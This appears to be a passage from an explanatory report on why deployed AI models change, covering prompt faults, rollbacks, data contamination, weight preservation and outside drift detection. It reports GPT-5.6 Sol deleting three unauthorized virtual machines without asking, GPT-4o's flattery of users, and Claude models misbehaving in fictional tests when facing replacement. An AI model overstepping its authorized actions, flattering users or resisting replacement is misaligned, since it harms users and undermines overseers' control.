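Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One, run only internally, concerned how Anthropic's servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested builds meant for customers. The change had already passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Afterward, the company had two of its models review the faulty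 code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic shipped the length limit, which capped final answers and restricted text between tool calls to 25 words, on the same day as Opus 4.7. A programmer whose results got worse that day would naturally have suspected the new model. To isolate the prompt's effect, Anthropic ran an ablation that changed the prompt while keeping the weights fixed. The 3% drop on one test appeared in both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, so the new model could not be the whole explanation.

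Anthropic does not report the number of questions in the test or a margin of error, and in a broad set of tests, the score on one may drop by chance. Chance is less likely here because the same drop appeared in two models. The instruction also took effect alongside other changes to the prompt, so it might have done less harm in the prompt Anthropic used a month earlier.

### Prompt changes that bypassed review

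A prompt edit can take effect within minutes, and it may not go through the checks that new weights would. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the change was unauthorized and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa when users asked about other things. Users noticed, and heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem ended within a few hours.

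This fault was much easier to trace than Anthropic's because it was sudden, bizarre and about one subject. Similar answers to unrelated questions point to an instruction that applies to every conversation. But Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible. xAI could have tested this by asking Grok about the death toll many times with the old prompt and with the new one.

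xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Later in 2025, xAI reversed other changes to Grok's prompt after the chatbot gave racist responses.

The person who edited the prompt in May bypassed xAI's review process. A change log that relies on employees to submit their changes would probably have missed the edit. Having the serving software automatically record the prompt used for each request is safer. xAI promised stricter checks and a 24-hour team to monitor for incidents. It also began publishing Grok's prompts, which outsiders can compare with the chatbot's behavior.

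### When two layers interact

Sometimes a problem comes from the combination of weights and prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* describes a case from OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorized the model to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. The model could not find them, so it deleted three others without asking. OpenAI observed that such behavior can be more pronounced when the system prompt emphasizes persistence. An instruction to keep trying may be harmless with one model but risky with another that is more inclined to improvise when it meets an obstacle.

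To find such an interaction, a company has to test both sets of weights with both prompts. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 80% | 79% |
| New weights | 82% | 75% |

The new prompt lowers the score by 1 point with the old weights and by 7 points with the new ones, so the interaction accounts for 6 of those 7 points. A team that tested the new prompt on the old weights would see almost no harm, and a team that tested the new weights with the old prompt would see an improvement. Releasing both changes together would still leave users with a score 5 points lower than before. Restoring the old prompt would fix this and keep the better weights.

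Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also told its developers to limit any instruction written for one model to that model.

Large launches often change too many layers for such a simple comparison. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it also introduced ChatGPT Work and redesigned its desktop app. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes significant optimizations at every major layer of the company's stack. After the launch, some multi-agent workflows got worse, and users complained that the highest reasoning mode used up their allowances. OpenAI responded by adjusting the default settings and the model menu so they no longer steered people toward unnecessarily expensive options. A user who saw a difference the following week might have been getting a different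 amount of reasoning from the same model.

### Keeping the layers apart

For each answer, a useful log records the checkpoint, prompt, reasoning effort, product build, server group, sampling software and any active experiments. Engineers can then sort bad answers by any of these. If Anthropic's log had listed the display experiment for every Claude Code session, engineers could have compared sessions with and without it and might have seen that the storage bug appeared mostly in one group.

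Changing one layer at a time also helps. The hypothetical canary release took three days to detect a 3-point fall, so a company that changed the prompt, then the reasoning effort and then the serving software would need nine days to check all three separately. That is manageable if the company updates its weights every ten weeks. If it updates them every five hours, the weights will change during every check.

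Such a company can still run an A/B test of a prompt, as long as both groups move through the same series of checkpoints. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the prompt caused the difference, at least in combination with those checkpoints. The company can test a new setting at the same time with a second random split, so each user counts in both comparisons. This saves time, but the experiments at Anthropic show why the company also needs a group of users who are in no experiments.

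A feature flag is a software switch that turns a change on or off for chosen users without a new release. BoundaryML (2025), a company that makes tools for AI developers, calls flags essential for AI systems because these systems fail in subtle ways. It also advises teams to roll back immediately and investigate later. Flags make it easy to roll back a prompt line or a default setting. They are less precise for weights, because a flag can change which checkpoint users get but cannot switch off part of what a checkpoint has learned.

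After an update, engineers can keep a small group of users on the old version for a few weeks as a comparison. If answers get worse for the updated users but not for this group, the update is the likely cause. If answers get worse for both groups, the cause is probably something they share, such as the servers or a change in what people are asking. The company can run a fixed set of questions to find out which. But users in the old group have to wait for improvements, so a company shouldn't withhold urgent safety fixes from them.

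Anthropic has also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make its models less capable. In a soak period, a new version stays in limited use for a set time before wider release, so that problems that take longer to appear can be found. The storage bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a quick automated test could easily have missed it. But weeks of internal testing did not reveal the harm from the length limit, so more time alone is not enough to catch every problem.

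InfoQ (2026) puts part of the blame on Anthropic's staff using different builds of Claude Code from the public. Anthropic now wants more staff to use the exact public build. That should expose more faults before or soon after release, although the display experiment hid the storage bug in most command-line sessions even on builds meant for customers. Staff would also need to use the product as customers do, including keeping the same default settings and leaving sessions idle overnight.

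### Serving faults in the training data

If a company trains on user feedback, a serving fault can eventually cause a fault in the weights. Users who get bad answers from a misconfigured server may rate them down or delete the generated code, and the company will then train on those reactions as if the model had caused them. The routing fault on Anthropic's own servers lasted about 30 days before the fix began. At one update every five hours, a company would train 144 new versions in that time, and could train each on some of the affected conversations.

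A sampling bug can also distort reinforcement learning. The policy-gradient formula assumes that each response comes from the model's own probabilities. If the serving software drops the most likely token, it samples from different probabilities, and training can push the weights in the wrong direction even when users' reactions are fair.

Anthropic does not report that either of these things happened in 2025. But a company with a complete log could leave out every response from a faulty server before the next training step. If it discovered the fault later, it could use the log to find which checkpoints had already been trained on those responses.

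## What a rollback restores and what it does not

Rolling back a faulty release protects users from further harm, but it cannot undo what happened while the faulty version was in use.

### How a rollback works

To prepare for a rollback, the company saves the current weights before the release, together with the system prompt, settings and serving software that go with them. If a company releases new weights on Monday, rewrites the prompt to suit them on Wednesday, and restores only the old weights on Friday, users get the old weights with the new prompt, a combination nobody has tested.

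The company also needs enough chips to run the old version. If every server is running the new version, engineers have to switch them back in batches while the rest keep serving users. Taking a tenth of the servers out at a time increases the load on the others by about 11%. A standby group of servers with the old version already loaded makes the rollback faster, but the company pays for chips that are mostly idle.

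Engineers then move users back, usually in stages in case the old version no longer works properly with the rest of the product. Finally, they check that the fault has gone. Confirming that a success rate has risen from 77% back to 80% takes as many answers as detecting the fall did, but the answers arrive much faster once everyone is on the old version. If the fault is still there, the cause is probably something other than the new version, such as the servers.

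How old the standby version should be depends on how long it takes to notice a fault. If that takes three days, as in the hypothetical canary release, a company that updates every ten weeks can keep the previous version ready. A company that updates every five hours will have released about 14 more versions by then, and the latest of them will probably share the fault. It needs a standby version more than three days old, and rolling back to that version loses every improvement made since.

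### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update took place over six calendar days in April 2025.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reached all users |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and changed the system prompt late that night |
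| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI began a full rollback |
| Tuesday, April 29 | The rollback finished, about 24 hours after it began |

OpenAI spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. As a result, some users had the faulty weights for about five days. A company that releases a version every five hours could release 24 more in that time.

OpenAI changed the prompt to reduce the harm while it prepared the rollback. A prompt change needs no training or spare servers, so a company can apply it almost at once. But the tendency to flatter was still in the weights, and the new prompt could help only as far as the model followed it. Changing a chatbot's prompt also does nothing for developers who use the same weights with their own prompts. OpenAI does not report how much flattery remained between Sunday night and the end of the rollback.

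A later patch shows how a fault can persist in a model while an instruction suppresses it. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, employees immediately noticed the model's tendency to mention goblins, and the company added an instruction to suppress it. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, so users can bring the behavior back.

The rollback removed the whole GPT-4o update, including its changes to memory and its newer data. OpenAI could have tried to remove only the reward based on thumbs ratings, but that would have meant training and testing another version while users waited. Sometimes the improvements a rollback would remove matter more than the fault. If an update makes a model slightly too chatty but also stops it from helping with cyberattacks, the developer should probably keep the update and patch the chattiness.

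### What remains after a rollback

Users were rating GPT-4o's answers while the flattering version was in service, and training a later version on those ratings can make it flatter users again. The five days that version was in service are about 7% of a ten-week collection period, so a company on that schedule could discard the ratings from those days and still have most of its data. A company that trains every five hours would have only ratings of the faulty version in its latest data, and would have to wait for users to rate the restored one. OpenAI does not say what it did with the ratings from those days.

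In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage contaminated data can do. They simulated a deployed model that solved school math problems, and retrained it on three batches of logs in which 15%, 25% and then 40% of the examples were misleading. In one example, "bought" had become "didn't buy" but the answer still assumed a purchase. Nobody corrected the answers for about 30% of the failures on altered problems, so the model trained on its own mistakes. Its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first batch and had recovered only to 64.7% by the third.

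Correcting the answers was not enough. In a separate test where every example had a correct answer, a model trained on all the data scored about 64%, compared with 71% for one trained only on clean problems. The logs were artificial and covered one kind of task, but the results suggest that a company should remove suspect conversations from its training data instead of repairing them.

Conversations with a rolled-back model are easy to remove from the company's data if each one is labeled with its date and model version. Removal is much harder once the company has copied the model's answers into other data sets, as OpenAI did when it reused model-written responses for fine-tuning.

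Stored memories also survive a rollback. Suppose a flattering model tells a user that a risky business plan is brilliant and saves a note that the plan is sound. After the rollback, the older, more critical model may read that note and accept it. The company could delete every memory written during the faulty period, but it would also delete accurate ones, such as a food allergy the user mentioned that week. Conversations that began before the rollback have a similar problem, because the earlier flattery remains in the context the model uses to write its next answer.

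Restoring the old weights also does not reverse decisions that people may have made on the model's advice. OpenAI says the faulty GPT-4o could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. Rolling back an agent does not undo its actions either, so the old version of GPT-5.6 Sol would not bring back the virtual machines that the model deleted by mistake. A programmer who spent a week rewriting prompts to suit a new version may also get worse results when the old one returns.

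Finally, the fault may already be in the next model. GPT-5.5 had started training when OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to the reward for the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Going back to GPT-5.4 would have made the mentions less frequent but not stopped them, and users would have lost everything else new in GPT-5.5. OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern after launching GPT-5.1, so a version without it might have been more than five months old.

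A company that rolls back must therefore also check the models it is still training. If one of them started from the faulty checkpoint, or used the same reward or data, the company may need to restart its training. A company that updates every five hours will nearly always have such a model, because it starts training the next checkpoint soon after releasing the last one.

### Reverting or training further

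Instead of rolling back, a company can keep the faulty version and train it further until the fault disappears, as Cursor did with Composer's broken tool calls and excessive questions. Pioneer Agent, by contrast, discards updates that make the score worse. Atreja and colleagues at Fastino Labs built this system, which uses a large language model to improve small, specialized models. They argue that repeated fine-tuning stops making progress mainly because fixes pile up, each with new side effects.

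The system starts with a log of a deployed model's mistakes. It sorts them by cause, then writes a training set that mixes corrected answers, similar-looking cases with different answers, and some of the model's earlier training data. After training, it tests the new model on the logged mistakes and on a sample of requests the old model handled correctly. By default, it accepts the update only if the new model corrects at least 96% of the logged mistakes and gets no more than two of the sampled requests wrong.

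In one trial, a small model sorted customers' requests into 30 categories, using part of CLINC150, a public data set. It got 453 of 2,999 requests wrong. After one round of training on 1,254 examples, it got 450 of those 453 right, or 99.3%, while one of the 198 answers in the sample went from right to wrong. One of the three remaining errors was a mistake in the data set, which labeled a weather question as one about a replacement bank card. Pioneer Agent added 17 examples aimed at the other two and trained the model again. The score fell to 98.5%, so Pioneer Agent restored the version from the first round.

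The fall was only about four answers, which could be chance. But the first version had just two real errors remaining, so reverting gave up very little. The 99.3% does not measure how well the model would handle new requests, because the training data included corrected versions of the same mistakes.

The limit of two broken answers is strict for the sample but gives a weaker guarantee about the full set of requests. Two failures in a sample of 198 are consistent with a true rate of about 3%, which would mean around 80 new errors across all 2,546 requests that the old model had handled correctly.

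Further training can work when each round has a clear target. On a spam-filtering task, Pioneer Agent added examples of spam that the model had missed, which made the model flag more ordinary messages by mistake. Adding examples of ordinary messages corrected this. Three such rounds, with 55 new examples in total, raised the model's score from 0.983 to 0.997 on a scale where 1 means no missed spam and no false alarms.

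Pioneer Agent also makes its updates easier to undo by retraining from the original base model each time. No weight changes carry over from earlier rounds, so retraining on an older training set should restore the older behavior. Saving the old weights as well is safer, because training twice on the same data can give different results.

Retraining from the base after every update is practical for small models, which take 2 to 30 minutes to train. Atreja and colleagues estimate that the whole CLINC150 run took an hour and cost $3.48. Doing the same for a model like GPT-4o would cost far more, and Cursor could hardly do it every five hours. For large models, the practical equivalent is to restart training from the last known good checkpoint without the suspect data.

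### When users want to keep a version

A rollback also takes a version away from people who may like it. Users who have relied on a version for a year can object strongly, as OpenAI found when it replaced GPT-4o altogether.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users in response to protests. VentureBeat reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

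*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the #Keep4o protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, and 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. Posts that described the change as forced or imposed were over three times as likely as others to demand rights or a say in the decision, though only 31 posts described it that way. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they are evidence of why some people objected, but not of how many users agreed with them.

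In Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts up to March 2026, 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. A newer model can score higher on every test and still not replace the older one for these users.

Returning GPT-4o to ChatGPT's model menu did not fully restore it. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had chosen. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had improved in warmth and creativity. Campaigners replied that the figure was misleading because free users could not choose GPT-4o and ChatGPT kept switching other users to GPT-5.

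A company deciding whether to roll back a popular version needs evidence of harm as well as evidence of popularity. Some people see users' attachment to a model as a reason to withdraw it. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that their campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. That may be true of some users, but it does not explain the complaints about lost work.

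Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but they soon lost access to the version that ChatGPT users knew. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated snapshot, but Wu found that it never did. Developers could reach the ChatGPT version only through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI removed on February 17, 2026, leaving snapshots from 2024. When those snapshots shut down in January 2027, any models fine-tuned from them will stop working too, though OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model.

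Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o before the February deadline. An imitation may capture the tone, but without the original weights it is a different model.

### Promises to keep the weights

Storing a model is much cheaper than running it. A copy of a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte. Releasing a version every ten weeks would add about 5 terabytes a year, and releasing one every five hours would add about 1,750. A company that can train such a model can store even the larger amount, and it could save space by keeping every checkpoint for a month and only one a week after that. But it could not keep 1,750 versions ready to answer users.

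In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the loss to users who value a particular model and to research. It also cites a safety risk, because some Claude models have misbehaved in fictional tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went beyond anything seen at other AI companies.

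Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chatbot and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* contains no promise to do the same for other models.

OpenAI has made no similar promise about GPT-4o, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). In July 2026, a coalition asked the company to release the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. By October, the coalition had received no reply.

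Preserved weights make a later rollback possible, but the behavior users saw also depended on system prompts, settings and serving software, which Anthropic's promise does not mention. An engineer who loads a 2025 model's weights years later, on different chips and with a different prompt, may not be able to reproduce the answers that people remember or complained about.

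## What people outside the company can detect

Customers and researchers have to judge from a model's answers whether it has changed, because they can't see the company's training data, saved checkpoints or full release log. They often suspect changes they can't prove. A few months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many users were convinced it had become worse. OpenAI denied making it worse.

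### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to prove the users right. They gave the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. The first version of their paper included a test in which the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. GPT-4's March snapshot got 97.6% right and its June snapshot 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

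A revised version of the paper added composite (non-prime) numbers and several new tasks. Some of GPT-4's results improved and others got worse.

| Task for GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |
| Questions that need facts from several Wikipedia passages | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
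| Programs that passed their tests exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Opinion survey questions | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |
| Sensitive questions it should decline | 21% answered | 5% answered |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. On the prime and composite numbers, for example, it improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the difference could be due to chance. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's survey answers changed. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the difference came from the update. Kaplan considers this the closest published counterpart to comparing a version with itself, and points out that earlier studies of drift in deployed models don't report how small a change they could have detected.

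### Changed behavior or lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the first version of the paper showed a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. A model can still have a skill that a particular prompt no longer brings out. They also noted that a model could get a perfect score on the prime test by calling every number prime. After trying 500 composite numbers, they found that neither version of GPT-4 was any good at the task, since the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

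The revised paper partly resolves this. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, its overall score of 84.0% means that it also got about 70% of the composites right, so it wasn't calling every number prime. But these composites were easier than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor used. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out all such numbers because a model can spot many of them from the last digit. The revision shows that the March version did better on a balanced test, but not that it could handle harder composites.

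According to the revision, accuracy probably dropped because GPT-4 stopped following the instruction to think step by step. That instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June, when the average length of its responses had fallen from 638 characters to 4. A different prompt might have restored the step-by-step reasoning.

The programming result changed even more. The prompt had asked for code only, but the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems (35 of 50) and the March version passed 52% (26 of 50). With so few problems, that difference could be chance. But the June version was clearly no worse at programming, even though its score on the original test had fallen by four-fifths.

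Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the distinction between changed formatting and a lost skill does little to help someone whose product has stopped working. A program that automatically runs code written by GPT-4 fails in either case. The distinction matters more for the repair, because a developer can strip out formatting marks in an afternoon but can't restore the skill.

Chen and colleagues knew the model had changed because OpenAI had labeled the two snapshots as different versions. Detecting an unannounced change requires repeatedly testing the model offered under the same name, which soon becomes expensive. One public project ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

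### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Log-probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues used in their experiments with the letter "x", is far cheaper. It works only with APIs that return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. These come as logarithms, so 50% appears as about −0.69.

The tester sends the prompt "x", asks for a single token of output, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. Because these fluctuate from one request to the next, the tester repeats the request and averages the values for each token. Later the tester collects a second batch in the same way. The difference between the batches is

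S = (1/m) × Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where m is the number of different tokens that appeared, aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first batch, and bᵢ is its average in the second. Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in the first batch and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.4 in the second. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so S is 0.2.

A permutation test then shows whether chance could explain a difference of that size. The tester mixes all the responses together, repeatedly splits them at random into two new batches, and recalculates S each time. If the model hasn't changed, it shouldn't matter which batch a response came from, so the random splits should often give an S as large as the original. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.2, the p-value is 0.01, and the model has probably changed.

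Chauvin and colleagues tested how reliably the method could tell their five small models from 58 altered copies of each. It scored 0.92 overall, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It could detect a single training step or the removal of about one weight in 1,000, whereas a test of 100 algebra questions could detect a removal only when it reached about one weight in 16. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending one request an hour costs 14 cents a year.

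Detection from outside works less well on LoRA adapters. In one small Qwen model, a single step of adapter training changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training. A company that updates its model through adapters would therefore be harder to monitor, at least while the changes are small.

### Four months of monitoring

Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 to see how often deployed models change. Each endpoint was one model served by one of ten providers, and many were available for only part of the period. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year.

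Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that doesn't fully explain the imbalance. The seven providers that mainly host open models had about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. A host can change how it runs a model even when the weights are public. For example, it might store the weights with less precision to save money, or replace the serving software.

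OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. This is some evidence that the company keeps its promise to leave snapshots unchanged, though the researchers counted only large shifts. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and far outside the endpoint's normal range. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The method could detect a single training step in the laboratory, but a change that small probably wouldn't have met these criteria.

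The researchers also couldn't confirm what they found. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial. On one endpoint, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a small edit to the software that converts tokens into text.

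### Tests that need only the answers

Most providers don't reveal log probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues checked 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many providers, only 23% returned them. A provider can also make the test more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI set a minimum of 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

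Without the probabilities, testers have to compare the model's answers. One older method compares the wording of 50-token responses to 25 prompts, and another compares scores on a benchmark. Both work with almost any model but need many more tokens.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes with fewer tokens. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. Suppose an update raises one of the tied scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the model then picks that token 50.25% of the time instead of 50%, and confirming that difference would take more than 600,000 answers from each version. At a temperature of 0.001, the model picks that token more than 99.99% of the time, so a tester can see after a few tries that the answer no longer varies.

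Some prompts produce more than one answer even at the lowest temperature available. They are surprisingly common, partly because computers round the scores a model gives to possible answers. To find them, a tester sends short random prompts three times each at that temperature and keeps any whose answers differ. The tester then samples five of these prompts 50 times each to record which answers are normal. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt, or 15 in all.

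| Test | What the tester must be able to see | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | The first token of 15 answers | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 100 algebra questions | Short answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Wording of responses to 25 prompts | 50 tokens of each response | 0.67 | $146 |

The score for border inputs comes from a later experiment with more models, so the comparison is approximate. In that experiment, the best older method that uses only answers scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

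Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Their method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token of the final answer comes after reasoning that the tester can't see. The method also depends on a low temperature, which Anthropic's current API doesn't let developers set. For such models, testers may have to go back to comparing longer answers or benchmark scores.

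In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One had a public explanation. The provider Together AI had announced in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a 14-billion-weight model.

Both low-cost methods suit models that are supposed to stay the same, and would be much less useful for a model like Composer, which Cursor may update every five hours. A day of log-probability readings would mix about five versions, and constant changes would become part of the endpoint's normal range. In the trial of border inputs, a change counted only if the readings were steady for at least four days before and after it, long enough for Cursor to release 19 versions. Users already know that Composer changes often, but to find out whether it is getting better or worse, outsiders have to test its behavior.

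### One name, two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In each 20-turn conversation, another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user open to strange theories. One conversation began with the user saying that overheard remarks and advertisements seemed to answer their thoughts.

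Graders marked each response for four kinds of good behavior, such as disagreeing with a false claim or suggesting outside help, and four kinds of bad behavior, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

In part of their study, Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of SpiralBench, a benchmark that had tested the same alias in mid-August. The comparison used the 14 opening messages that both tests shared, and GPT-5 graded both sets of results. In August, the model showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

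They also tested GPT-4o through its own alias on both dates, and its results stayed about the same, so the reversal probably didn't come from differences in how the two teams ran the test. Using one grader also helps. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases, if they stay constant, mostly cancel out in a before-and-after comparison.

The size of the reversal is less certain. Each October conversation ran only once, so the study doesn't show how much the results vary between attempts. Two research assistants who graded the October conversations also found more good behavior than bad, but by a factor of about 2.6.

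Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this what changed. The documentation described the alias as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using, so the company was free to replace the weights, but it could also have changed the instructions or filters around them. Researchers can't go back and test the August version because OpenAI never offered that model as a dated snapshot.

Tests through the API may also fail to show what ChatGPT users see. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as in ChatGPT, and it was about 40 times as likely to suggest outside help in ChatGPT as through the API. Kirgis and colleagues tested the ChatGPT versions by having research assistants paste every message by hand, which would be hard to repeat after every update.

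### Public trackers of coding tools

Several public websites test coding tools every day and publish the results. MarginLab, for example, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. It uses the tool much as a customer would, so it can detect changes to the prompt, reasoning effort or surrounding software as well as to the model's weights.

The tracker's main weakness is its small number of tasks. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the pass rate has to change by about 13.8 points in a day to be statistically significant. This threshold falls to 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks) and 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks). Changes have to be larger than these thresholds to be detected reliably. A one-day fall would have to be about 20 points for the tracker to have an 80% chance of catching it.

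A short fault can therefore go unnoticed. In January 2026, after a discussion of MarginLab's results began on Hacker News, a member of the Claude Code team wrote that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the software around the model on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. MarginLab's tracker runs about 100 tasks in two days, enough to detect a change of roughly 10 points. The employee didn't say how much the fault had affected results, so it is unclear whether the fault caused the decline users were discussing.

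One of the creators of SWE-bench, a set of programming tests, suggested in the same discussion that the tracker run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. MarginLab's creator acknowledged on Hacker News that the daily results weren't very useful yet, but said that even 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices. At that rate, the suggested schedule would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. MarginLab was using a $200-a-month subscription instead.

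The tasks also come from SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark are broken, for example because their tests reject correct solutions. Broken tasks can make a real decline look smaller. If 15 of the 50 tasks fail whatever the model does, a 10-point fall on the other 35 will look like a 7-point fall overall. Broken tasks don't create a false decline, since they are broken every day.

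*Did They Nerf Claude?*, another public tracker, tests Claude on 50 difficult science questions twice a day. It excludes 21 results because the subscription had reached its usage limit or Anthropic's servers had partly failed, and six more because early runs used 200 questions instead of 50. Some of the usage-limit and server failures could otherwise have been mistaken for a decline in the model.

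### What disclosure would add

Outside tests can often show that a model has changed, but they rarely show what changed or whether it matters. The most sensitive tests reveal the least about behavior, because a shift in the probabilities of what follows the letter "x" might come from a new safety fix, a different chip or a serious fault. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as an inexpensive way to decide when to run more thorough tests. Those tests can show that a model has started to flatter users or write worse code, but the cause could still be in the weights, the prompt or the servers. Even Anthropic, which could inspect all three, took more than a week to find the storage bug in Claude Code.

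A public change log would help outsiders narrow down the cause of a change. Together AI's log explained one of the eight changes that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues had detected, and suggested an explanation for two more. Commenting on the 2023 dispute over GPT-4, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that the model had become worse, but thought that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story".

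But a log of intended changes doesn't cover mistakes. Fortune (2026) reports that when users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic said it had listed two of its changes in a public changelog. Users didn't learn that three separate errors were responsible until the company published its full investigation. They could not have learned from an entry about making idle sessions cheaper to resume that the tool was losing its earlier reasoning.

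A list of release dates would be of little use for a model that changes several times a day. Labeling every answer with the version details that a good internal log records would help more, because users could then check whether bad answers came mostly from one version. The company could also publish regular comparisons with a fixed older version and keep that version available to outside researchers so they could repeat the tests.

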